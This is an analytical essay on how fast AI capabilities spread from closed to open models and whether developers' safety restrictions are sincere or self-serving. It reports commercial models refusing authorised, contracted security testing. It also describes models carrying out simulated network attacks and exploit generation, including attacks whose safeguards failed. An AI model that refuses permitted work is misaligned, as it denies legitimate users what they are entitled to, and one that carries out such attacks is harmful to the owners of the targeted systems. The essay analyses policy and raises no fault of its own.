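The gap seems to be longer in hacking. AISI estimated in July 2026 that open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June by the Chinese developer Z.ai, did about as well as February's Claude Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks, but only as well as the previous November's Opus 4.5 on long simulated attacks. GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, was six to seven months behind in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Epoch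 AI and AISI used different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap had widened since July.

How long restrictions hold depends heavily on the capability, as shown by Kimi K3, which Moonshot launched on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of building websites and other user interfaces. K3 came third on the general index run by Artificial Analysis (2026). The company judged it comparable to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released less than three months before K3.

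K3 was much weaker at hacking. AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested it on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. K3 never took full control by running code of its choice, while the strongest models did so for 20 of the 41 on average, according to CAISI (2026). K3 completed the 32-step network attack on which AISI had tested Mythos Preview in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models by then succeeded in six or seven.

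That single success still matters because it came about 100 days after Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the simulation, in April, and K3's developer planned to give the model away. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. The more advanced skill of building exploits, which was one of Anthropic's main reasons for withholding Mythos Preview, took longer to spread.

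By October, that skill was spreading too. Mozilla publishes some Firefox security fixes in the source code before users receive the update, so attackers can study a fix to find the flaw it repairs. Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The exploits needed only one click from the victim. Firefox users could therefore no longer depend on restrictions at Anthropic and OpenAI to protect them from this kind of attack, although the result doesn't show that GLM-5.3 is as good as Mythos Preview.

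Defenders who get early access to a closed model can have more time than the gap suggests, because the gap is measured from the model's public release. Restrictions can also provide less protection than the gap suggests, since a criminal may not need the best model. AISI warned against applying its results to other capabilities, so they don't show how long a restriction on dangerous biology would hold.

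### Time to adapt

In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between a dangerous capability's first appearance and its wide availability. She argues that governments can't indefinitely keep capabilities from spreading without very intrusive controls, so they should use the buffer to prepare.

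The buffer ends mainly because costs fall. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, 2023) describes two effects of more efficient training methods and chips. More people can afford to build a model of a given ability, and the richest developers can build a better one for the same money. The richest developers therefore tend to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and others reach them later as they get cheaper.

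Suppose a model with some dangerous ability costs $100 million to train, and the cost falls by two-thirds each year. After four years it costs about $1.2 million. At first only a few dozen organisations might be able to afford to train one, but eventually thousands could. The first developer would do little to prevent this by keeping its own model secret for all four years.

Using a capability also gets cheaper. AISI compared DeepSeek V4-Pro with Claude Opus 4.5, which had come out five months earlier and performed about as well on short hacking tasks. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus cost about 45 times as much, at $12.50 per task compared with 28 cents for DeepSeek. Epoch AI has found that models small enough to run on a home graphics card match the best models of a year earlier.

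How long the buffer needs to be depends on how much work defenders have to do. If rivals need six months to match a restricted model and defenders need four to repair most systems, the restriction works well, because defenders finish those repairs two months before attackers get the capability. If the developer had released the model immediately, attackers could have exploited unrepaired systems for four months.

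If defenders need two years, the same restriction leaves them exposed for 18 months instead of 24. If they work at a steady pace, they will have repaired only a quarter of the systems when the rival model arrives, and attackers can target any of the rest. That may be little better than an immediate release. To protect everyone, the restriction would have to last four times as long, but the first developer can't ensure that because it doesn't control its rivals.

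But defenders can shorten the repairs, and each month they save reduces exposure as much as another month of delay. If paying more programmers cut the repair time from two years to nine months, the same six-month restriction would leave only three months of exposure. Without that help, a developer that restricts its model may just postpone the attacks.

Defenders need very different amounts of time to fix their systems. Most people's browsers update themselves, so a fix reaches them quickly. A hospital with an old scanner may have to wait for the manufacturer to write a patch, then find a night when it can switch the scanner off to install it. A six-month buffer could be long enough to protect the browsers but nearly useless for the scanner.

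### Two discoveries in cryptography

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government, and they withheld the methods and exact dates of the discoveries. They said the findings were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the new post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist future quantum computers.

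Anthropic and OpenAI did not say whether they had found the same weakness. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic and OpenAI findings on elliptic curve encryption alarm NSA* (2026) relays a New York Times report that they had, based on unnamed sources. According to the report, Anthropic found a flaw in October in elliptic-curve cryptography, a common way of protecting online data, and OpenAI largely reproduced the result in November.

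If Anthropic and OpenAI found it independently within about two months, a third developer with a similar model could probably find it soon. But OpenAI may have had a hint about where to look from a rumour that Anthropic had found something. Mathematicians find it much easier to solve a problem once they know a solution exists. A third developer now has that advantage too, because the public warnings revealed that there is something to find.

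If a less advanced developer is four to seven months behind in the ability the discovery requires, its models would reach the level of October 2026 between February and May 2027. The developer would then still have to look for the weakness and find it. These dates are a rough guess, since the measured gaps cover general ability and hacking, not mathematical research. They also compare released models, whereas these discoveries came from unreleased models that may have been further ahead.

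Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, and the most critical ones earlier, so they may be just in time. Most other organisations will take longer. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's timetable gives even the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030. The National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but did not bring the deadline forward.

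Ollie Whitehouse, the agency's technology chief, said that about 70% of British internet traffic already uses post-quantum encryption and that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the weakness. But foreign intelligence services might, and they can store encrypted messages now to read later. Moving to the new standards won't protect messages already collected.

Withholding the method is better justified here than for an ordinary software flaw. Programmers usually have to know what a flaw is to fix it, but the remedy for these weaknesses already exists, and organisations can install it without learning how the attack works. They would still benefit from knowing which algorithms to replace first.

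The US government has gone further than keeping the results secret. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused their AI cryptography research at the request of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's code-breaking agency, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Anthropic had been waiting since October. The NSA was also considering whether to require security clearances for such work and a first look at any important findings. These rules could slow American companies' discovery of further weaknesses without slowing a Chinese developer, and defenders would meanwhile lose the warnings those companies might have given them.

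### Lost work

Restrictions also hinder defenders during attacks. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI had reduced their refusals for a test. The people defending Hugging Face were using commercial models whose refusals had not been reduced. *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), an analysis by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, points out that the defenders therefore had less capable tools than the attackers.

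Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in the article called this overstated, because a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. The incident is good evidence that a capable open model can help a skilled security team in an emergency, but most hospitals don't have such a team.

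Mishcon de Reya also reports that commercial models regularly refuse authorised security tests, even when the tester has a contract and written permission. It considers running an open model locally the only reliable way to do this work at present. The firm would still prefer several levels of access, with users accountable for what they do, to making every model open. Anthropic and OpenAI are attempting this with programmes for vetted defenders, which should make restrictions less of an obstacle to legitimate testing if small firms can get through the checks quickly.

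There is indirect evidence from biology that restrictions disrupt legitimate work. Anthropic loosened Fable's biology filters in September, in effect conceding that it could have avoided most of the earlier interruptions. Some interrupted users presumably got an adequate answer from the weaker model that replaced Fable. Others may have given up on harmless research, but nobody has counted them.

Restrictions hurt some people who want to modify a model for harmless purposes. Kembery and colleagues give the example of groups who retrain a model to work better in a language with little written material. If the developer doesn't allow retraining, speakers of that language are left with a worse product, and the restriction protects nobody unless retraining would also let someone remove the safeguards. A developer could preserve more of the benefit by offering retraining on its own computers and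 inspecting the results.

### Claims that outsiders can't check

Independent researchers need access to check a developer's claims. For their comparison with Kimi K3, the British and American institutes tested closed American models with the safeguards switched off to measure what the models could do. A university researcher with an ordinary account can only test the model and its filters together. If the model fails to write an exploit, the researcher may not know whether it was unable to or refused.

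Open weights remove this problem, and AISI uses them for some of its own safety research. Kembery and colleagues add that delay can be harmful. If today's models are fairly safe and later ones are not, now is the best time to study them, and researchers who have to wait for access may learn too late how to control later models.

Almost nobody could check the cryptography disclosure, and *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes experts trying to work out from limited information which algorithms were affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's advice that the discovery might be an attack on common elliptic curves. Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considered reliable that one such curve was broken, but noted that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people. The US standards agency, NIST, named no algorithms,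 and as Soghoian understands it, the people who knew the details had promised to keep them secret.

Soghoian, a privacy and security researcher, fears that the uncertainty will cause a rushed and expensive upgrade that knocks important systems offline. Publishing the attack would have been far more dangerous. But the government could have briefed a larger group of independent cryptographers and let them say which systems to replace first, which is close to what he recommends. By withholding the dates, Anthropic and OpenAI also made it harder for outsiders to judge how quickly someone else might make the same discovery.

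### A lead for some and a risk for others

Early access gives organisations advantages beyond security. Those approved for GPT-5.6 could build products with it before their competitors. Soghoian reports that Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said his company had received a briefing on the cryptography findings, so it could plan its response with information that most organisations did not have.

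Some of this unfairness is hard to avoid, because a repair at Cloudflare protects many smaller companies. A developer can limit it by choosing partners according to how many people they protect, and by ending the head start once the partners have made their repairs. Neither step helps a small security firm much if it loses clients to a larger competitor with better tools. These commercial advantages add to the danger that a few groups with exclusive access will become too powerful.

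Customers who get access can still lose it if the supplier withdraws the model, as happened in the June shutdown. A business can keep a second model ready, but it has to pay to test its software with both. If the second model also comes from a closed developer, a single government order or new safety rule might affect both at once. An open model on the business's own computers is a better backup, though the business has to maintain it and accept weaker performance on the hardest tasks.

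Users keep paying these costs for as long as the restriction lasts, even if it has stopped preventing harm. Suppose a restriction costs users $500 million a month and prevents $2 billion of damage a month for the first six months, until a rival publishes an equally capable model. If the developer ends the restriction then, the benefit exceeds the cost by $9 billion. If the developer keeps it for two years, the total cost reaches $12 billion, equal to the damage prevented, and after that the cost exceeds the benefit.

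## Are the safety arguments self-serving?

A company can keep profiting from a restriction that no longer prevents harm, so people reasonably ask whether profit was the aim from the start. Critics have accused AI developers of this for years, but their accusations differ. Some think developers make the dangers up. Others think the dangers are real but overstated, or that talking about them draws attention away from worse problems, or that executives believe their own warnings because believing them is profitable. Evidence for one of these charges may not support another.

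### The four charges

The bluntest charge is that developers invent dangers to sell their products. Customers and investors may assume that a model capable of bringing down a bank must also be good at office work. Ingram reports in *Anthropic's new Mythos model* that the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine calls this "business negging", after the trick of insulting people to attract them. Marcus accused Anthropic of much the same thing over Claude Mythos Preview.

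Ingram also describes a comparison by Jimmy Wales, the founder of Wikipedia, to 1995, when critics likened releasing a program that scanned networks for security holes to mailing rifles to random addresses. The disaster they feared never came. Past false alarms are a good reason to ask for proof when a developer warns of a new danger. But to show that the developer invented the danger, critics would need tests in which the model couldn't do what the developer said, or messages in which executives admitted they didn't believe their own warnings. Outside tests of Mythos Preview mostly confirmed the danger.

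Other critics accept that AI can be dangerous but say companies exaggerate the danger to win rules that would burden their rivals. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had made a similar accusation against the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in October 2023. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, told the Australian Financial Review that large companies were stoking fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models.

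If a company asked for a rule that burdens its rivals more than itself and adds little safety, that would be evidence that its safety arguments are self-serving, especially if it had rejected a fairer rule that would work as well. Timing is weaker evidence. Stokel-Walker (2026) points out in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that the big American developers are warning of risks just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial edge. But open models also become more dangerous as they become more competitive, so an honest developer would warn about them at the same time.

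Some critics argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. In March 2023, Timnit Gebru and her three co-authors on an influential paper about the dangers of language models objected that an open letter calling for a pause in AI development dwelt on hypothetical future systems and ignored exploited workers and the concentration of power in a few companies. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued in a 2024 paper with two colleagues that worry about hypothetical AI-made weapons had crowded out discussion of AI that armies already use for surveillance and targeting. Deepak P. (2024), in *AI Safety*, adds that the language of safety can make exploitative systems look respectable.

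The charge that talk of extinction distracts from present harms could be true even if nobody is lying or making money. If it were true, concern about present harms should fall as talk of extinction grows, and so far the evidence is against that. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, describes a study by Hoes and Gilardi in which people exposed to stories about AI extinction worried more about catastrophe but no less about current harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found the charge largely unsupported, because attention to immediate problems had held steady or grown. Congress also passed the Take It Down Act, a law against fake nudes, after two years of prominent warnings about extinction.

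The philosopher Huw Price, in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk. People can care about both, but a foundation can't spend the same grant on both. The 2026 review leaves open whether talk of extinction has shifted funding, expertise or regulators' attention, so the charge could be true of institutions even if it is false of the public.

The last charge is that the speaker is sincere but biased. Someone who believes that AI is dangerous, and that the careful company should therefore build it first, will find it easy to conclude that the safest plan is also the most profitable. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, warned of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good", as quoted by Constantin (2026) in *'Not a safe AI company'*. A series of close judgements that keep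 favouring the business would be evidence of bias. Anthropic went from having no adequate safeguards to launching Fable 5 a week later, which may be one example. This charge is the hardest of the four for a company to answer, because a company can be honest and still be biased.

### Regulatory capture

Sacks and LeCun both spoke of regulatory capture, in which rules or their enforcement come to serve the regulated industry, or its largest firms, instead of the public. In the classic version, set out by the economist George Stigler in 1971, established firms welcome strict rules, such as licences, because these keep newcomers out.

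Political scientists now use the term more broadly. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues defined capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. Under this definition, a company that blocks a good safety law has captured the process just as much as one that secures a bad licensing law. Lobbying alone isn't capture, since companies often know things regulators need to learn. A good rule that happens to suit a large firm isn't capture either.

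The economist Bruce Yandle explained in 1983 how people with moral motives and people with selfish ones can support the same rule. Some American states banned Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because their legal competitors had to close that day. The two groups didn't have to conspire or even meet. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban, and the bootleggers had money to keep it in place.

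The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists. Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI start-ups, had made the same comparison in 2023, casting the heads of large AI companies as the bootleggers.

Yandle's story is more useful for examining the details of a rule than for judging whether the rule is good. Drinking may really have ruined families, so the Sunday ban could have been a good law even though bootleggers profited from it. A tax on alcohol that paid for treatment might have satisfied the Baptists, but it would not have closed the bootleggers' competitors on Sundays. Similarly, safety advocates could be content with a rule that every highly capable model must pass the same test, whereas a closed developer seeking protection from competition would prefer a ban on open weights. The comparison with AI is imperfect because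 companies stand to make money whichever side wins.

### What researchers have found about lobbying

Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with experts in early 2024. The experts included people from Congress, universities and think tanks, but none then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. In 15 interviews, experts named agenda-setting as an important form of influence. For example, a company might publish its own safety policy, which lawmakers then use as the template for regulation. Experts mentioned direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, in 13 interviews, and influence over academics, who often depend on companies for money and computing power, in ten.

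Most of the experts feared that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of those doubted it was happening. One said developers had not yet turned their products into successful businesses, so they had little to protect. The other thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run could cost billions. Most of the experts did not think companies had captured American AI policy so far.

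These answers are weaker now because the large developers have far more to protect. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and cheap Chinese models now compete for its customers. Wei and colleagues also doubted the sincerity of some people who allege capture, and cited LeCun and Hugging Face's Clem Delangue among those whose accusations seemed self-serving. Both worked for companies that benefit from open models.

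Large developers have often opposed the strict rules that Stigler's theory predicts they would welcome. In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have imposed safety requirements on AI systems costing more than $100 million to build. The Signal (2024) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI lobbied heavily against it, and the governor vetoed it. The bill would not have covered rivals' cheaper systems, so the companies' opposition is more consistent with trying to avoid regulation than with using it to keep competitors out.

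Newer research suggests the same. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) searched 100 articles published around the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits, and found 249 cases that fit known patterns of corporate capture. Among the most common was the claim that regulation stifles innovation, which is nearly the opposite of fear-mongering. The articles cover only four events, so the counts don't show how common each tactic is in general.

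*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on possible American AI rules. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, which does not fit the theory that companies capture regulators by overwhelming them with technical information. The researchers found little sign that comments alone are a means of capture.

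Public comments are the easiest kind of lobbying to study, but perhaps the least important. In October 2026, someone leaked a draft federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. The company's head of federal affairs replied that the draft only put ideas it had advocated for months into legal language (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). That may be true, but without the leak, outsiders could not have compared the draft with Anthropic's public statements.

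Anthropic is also an exception to the general pattern. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* reports that no other developer has pushed harder for regulation. In Massachusetts, Anthropic endorsed a version of a bill that required independent testing every six months and let the attorney general sue companies that failed to comply. OpenAI endorsed a weaker version without those provisions, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). The accusation that companies use safety rules against rivals is therefore fairly weak against the industry as a whole, but it has to be judged separately for Anthropic.

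### The open-weights letter

In July 2026, while the Trump administration was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, 25 companies and organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026), a letter defending open weights. The first signatories included Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and Andreessen's venture capital firm. Google and OpenAI joined within days. According to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), Microsoft coordinated the letter, which had 235 signatories, not including Anthropic, by early August.

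The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups and universities use advanced models without paying to train them, increase competition, and free customers from depending on one supplier. They concede that developers lose control of weights after publishing them. But they think defenders need models comparable to those attackers will use, and that many people should be able to inspect and improve these models. They also warn that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

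Sacks wrote that Anthropic and its allies "won't stop until they kneecap open source". The venture capitalist Bill Gurley thought Anthropic was reluctant to sign because open models compete with its business, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights*.

In a post published by Anthropic on 27 July, Amodei replied that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do little to stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. He admitted that such a ban would shield American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal.

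He also wanted the United States to keep advanced chips and chip-making equipment from China, stop smuggling, and act against industrial-scale distillation. All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should have to pass safety tests before release, he argued. His main fear was that an authoritarian government would build stronger AI than America's and use it for conquest or repression. He also worried about people using AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks.

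Both sides opposed a ban on open weights and supported targeted legal measures against unlawful copying, although the signatories defended distillation as a normal technique. They disagreed about whether openness helps defenders more than attackers, and each side took its examples from a field that suited its case. The signatories used software, where outsiders can find and repair flaws. Amodei used biology, where a model might help someone make a virus quickly while a defence takes years. Amodei wanted testing to settle the question, but tests can show only what a model can do, not whether attackers or defenders will make better use of it.

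PPC Land relays an Axios report that makes Amodei's denial less reassuring. In it, a source said that leading AI labs, or people allied with them, had been asking officials for a ban on open-source models about two to four times a year. The source named no company, so this doesn't contradict Amodei, but it suggests that people in or close to the industry were asking for the protection he denied seeking.

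The Next Web also pointed out that when the government restricted Fable 5 in June, Anthropic objected that other models offered the same capability. This resembles the open-weights argument that a ban only takes capabilities away from people who obey it. Anthropic can answer that it wanted to sell access to a model it still controlled, not give the weights away, a position that is consistent but also convenient for the company.

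### Masnick's criticism

Masnick argued in Techdirt (2026) that Amodei opposed a ban on open models while supporting measures that would make good ones harder to build. He objected mainly to the crackdown on distillation. If every capable model has to pass a safety test, he reasoned, the test will catch dangerous models however they were made, so acting against distillation as well would hurt cheaper competitors without improving safety.

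This is a good objection if the danger is public misuse of a released model, but it doesn't answer Amodei's fear that an authoritarian government could train a model by distillation and give it to its army without submitting it for testing. To address that fear, the measures would have to target operations that help such governments. Also stopping an American start-up from learning from Claude's answers would protect Anthropic's business without weakening any foreign army.

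Masnick also warned that compulsory testing could become expensive box-ticking that only the largest companies can afford. If the tests cost $5 million per model, they would add 0.5% to a $1 billion training bill but 50% to a $10 million one. Amodei would exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities, which would remove most of this problem at first. But training gets cheaper every year. If the threshold stayed at today's level of capability, developers might eventually train a model above it for $1 million, and the tests would cost five times as much as the training. The government could avoid this by paying for the tests or by raising the threshold when older capabilities stop being dangerous.

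He was less critical of chip controls, which he thought had problems but weren't aimed at a business model. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm that doesn't sell AI models, had mixed views on Amodei's proposals. It found Anthropic's security concerns credible but thought that restricting access might favour large AI companies and would not stop sophisticated attackers.

### What each side stands to gain

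Anthropic sells access to closed models and has never released an open one, so it loses revenue when a customer switches to a free model. It also says Chinese developers have distilled Claude, so action against distillation would help it directly. Chip controls would slow its Chinese competitors, and Anthropic has no chip sales to lose.

Nvidia clearly benefits when more people can run capable models, and it would lose possible sales in China under the export controls Amodei wants. Anyone who runs an open model needs chips, and free models leave customers with more money to spend on them. Wing VC's estimates of profit margins imply that when customers spend $10 million on a closed developer's API, less than $2 million pays for running the model. When they spend the same amount with companies that host open models, $5.5 million to $6 million does. Cloud companies and chip makers share much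 of that money. They would gain less than these figures suggest if open models replaced closed ones, because closed developers also spend some of their profits on chips for training.

Other signatories had similar reasons. Microsoft rents out computers, Dell sells servers, and Hugging Face runs the main website for sharing open models. Venture capital firms invest in start-ups that would pay less for AI.

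OpenAI's and Google's decisions to sign are harder to explain, because both companies also sell closed models. Two days before the letter appeared, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. But signing didn't commit OpenAI to publishing anything, and it spared the company the criticism Anthropic received. OpenAI's signature is therefore weak evidence that it considers powerful open models safe, and Anthropic's refusal is also weak evidence that they are dangerous.

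### Motive and truth

A selfish motive doesn't make a claim false, but it does make the speaker's word weaker evidence. A locksmith who warns a customer that her door is easy to force would like to sell her a new lock. He may be right about the door, but he might have told her the same thing about a good one.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much weaker a warning is as evidence when the person giving it stands to gain. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of 100 new models are dangerous, and that a neutral expert warns about 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the harmless ones. She gives 45 correct warnings and five false ones, so a model she warns about has a 90% chance of being dangerous.

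Suppose a firm assesses 100 models, half of them dangerous. It warns about 90% of the dangerous models, but also about 60% of the harmless ones because warnings are good for its business. It therefore gives 45 correct warnings and 30 false ones, so its warning raises the chance that a model is dangerous from 50% to only 60%.

In the formula, each probability of danger is the rate of warnings about dangerous models divided by the sum of the two rates, because the odds started out even:

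- Neutral expert: 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9
- Interested firm: 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.6

Even a worthless warning wouldn't be evidence of safety. If a firm warned about 90% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones, its warning would leave a 50% estimate of danger unchanged. It is therefore a mistake to conclude that AI must be harmless because Anthropic profits from fear. Self-interested reassurance is also weak evidence, since a chip maker that calls open models safe would probably do so whether or not they were.

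An independent check is much more informative than another opinion from an interested party. If the neutral expert independently examines the 75 models the firm warned about, she will on average warn about 40.5 of the 45 dangerous ones and three of the 30 harmless ones. A model with both warnings has a 93% chance of being dangerous. Her warning alone would have raised the chance to 90%, so the firm's warning adds very little. A second firm that just repeated the first one's warning would add nothing.

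The 60% rate of false warnings may also be unfair to a company that warns about its own products, since the warning can drive away customers or invite regulation. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) describes a Financial Times analysis of public statements that AI companies made in 2026. About five in every 1,000 words from Anthropic and Amodei concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, compared with 0.6 from OpenAI and Altman. Critics said Anthropic's warnings had helped bring about the June order against its own models.

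Both companies sell closed models and wanted investors, so their shared incentive to frighten people can't by itself explain an eightfold difference. Anthropic may be more worried, or it may have made worry a bigger part of its brand. Either way, it has less reason to exaggerate when doing so would probably restrict Claude than when it would probably restrict a Chinese rival.

### Warnings from people with nothing to sell

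Many people who warn about AI have no product to promote. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a share of a Nobel Prize for his work on the technology, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about its risks. Yoshua Bengio, another leading researcher, issued a similar warning in May 2026. In October 2025, both men signed a statement calling for a halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until it was safe and had public support (SiliconANGLE, 2025). A halt would have stopped the leading companies' main project, so those companies are unlikely to have been behind the statement.

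Employees have also given warnings that could hurt their employer. After the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and said that AI might soon kill everyone, Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him. Fortune (2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. The company was preparing to sell shares at the time. Investors might be attracted by a claim that its product is dangerously powerful, but an admission that it doesn't know how to control the technology is unlikely to attract them.

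People without shares in AI companies can still be biased. Campaigners need donations and attention, and a scientist who has predicted disaster may not want to admit being wrong. But their warnings are less likely to have a developer's commercial bias, so they are a useful check on it.

The fear of losing control of AI is also older than the AI companies. The mathematician Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that machines would probably take control at some stage. The organisation now called MIRI was founded in 2000, 15 years before OpenAI and 21 before Anthropic. Some developers started their companies because of this fear. But this history is little help in judging a particular model or rule. Someone could share Turing's worry and still think it absurd to stop a university from using Claude for chip design.

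### The statement against Anthropic

In 2023, Hinton, Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which called for treating that risk as a global priority. In November 2026, the same organisation led *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. It also accuses the company of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public, and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

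CAIS published it the day before Anthropic's stock market debut, which raised more than $81 billion. Within a week it had over 1,000 signatories, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). They included Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, and the leaders of groups that want to pause AI development. They also included Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face. Marcus signed too, as did Huw Price, who had defended talk of extinction against its critics.

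The range of signatories shows that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but not that they all distrust it for the same reason. The text doesn't say the danger is invented. Soares can sign it because he thinks Anthropic is building something lethal, and Verdon can sign it because he dislikes the regulations Anthropic has asked for. Some signatories had interests of their own. Wolf's company depends on open models, and Igor Babuschkin runs an AI company. But many were mathematicians and philosophers with no obvious stake.

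Constantin reports three more specific accusations from CAIS: that Anthropic presented self-improving AI to investors as an advantage while warning about it, that in February it dropped its commitments to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Anyone can check the second accusation by comparing the company's old and new policies. The lobbying accusation is harder to assess, because the company has also supported bills stricter than its main competitor wanted.

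Twelve days after CAIS published the statement, Anthropic announced its delay in training and its pause on releasing new frontier models. It was evidently still willing to slow down alone, but a company that hasn't committed to pausing can resume at any time without breaking a promise.

### Five questions to ask about a restriction

Because outsiders can't know an executive's motives, they can start by asking whether the restriction costs the speaker money, since a sacrifice is harder to fake than a warning. An offer to make a sacrifice later is less convincing. In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a temporary worldwide halt to frontier development, but only if no competitor used it to get ahead. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) reports that this condition is widely seen as nearly impossible to meet soon.

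They can also ask whether the restriction binds the speaker, whether it matches the stated risk, whether outsiders can check the claims behind it, and whether it ends when the risk ends. The table applies these questions to four restrictions. For the June order, the speaker is the US government.

| | Withholding Mythos Preview | Fable 5's limit on AI research | The Grok paywall | The US order of 12 June |
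|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did it cost the speaker money? | Probably, unless Anthropic lacked the computers to serve more customers | Very little | Unclear, because X gained subscribers | No, Anthropic and its customers paid |
| Did it bind the speaker? | No | No | No, the separate Grok app still made free images | No, it exempted Americans |
| Did it match the stated risk? | Well for hacking, badly for ordinary work | Partly | Badly | Badly |
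| Could outsiders check? | Partly, through British government tests | Hardly, and Anthropic hid the limit at first | With difficulty, because X refused to give researchers data | Hardly, because it came in a private letter |
| Did it end with the risk? | Largely, when filters allowed a public release | Anthropic set no end date | Unclear, because some abuse continued | Officials lifted it after 18 days |

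Anthropic's safety reason is most credible for Mythos Preview. The model fails the second test, but this matters little because Anthropic feared that criminals would break into other people's systems, and its own engineers could use the model to repair those systems. Failing the same test matters much more for the limit on AI research, because Anthropic's own staff remained free to do the work it restricted as dangerous.

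A company can also do well on these questions for selfish reasons. Giving up two months of sales might be a cheap way to earn a reputation for responsibility before selling shares. A restriction that does badly on them can still be useful. The Grok paywall was a poor match for the problem and may have made X money, but it probably spared many women from having strangers digitally undress them in public.
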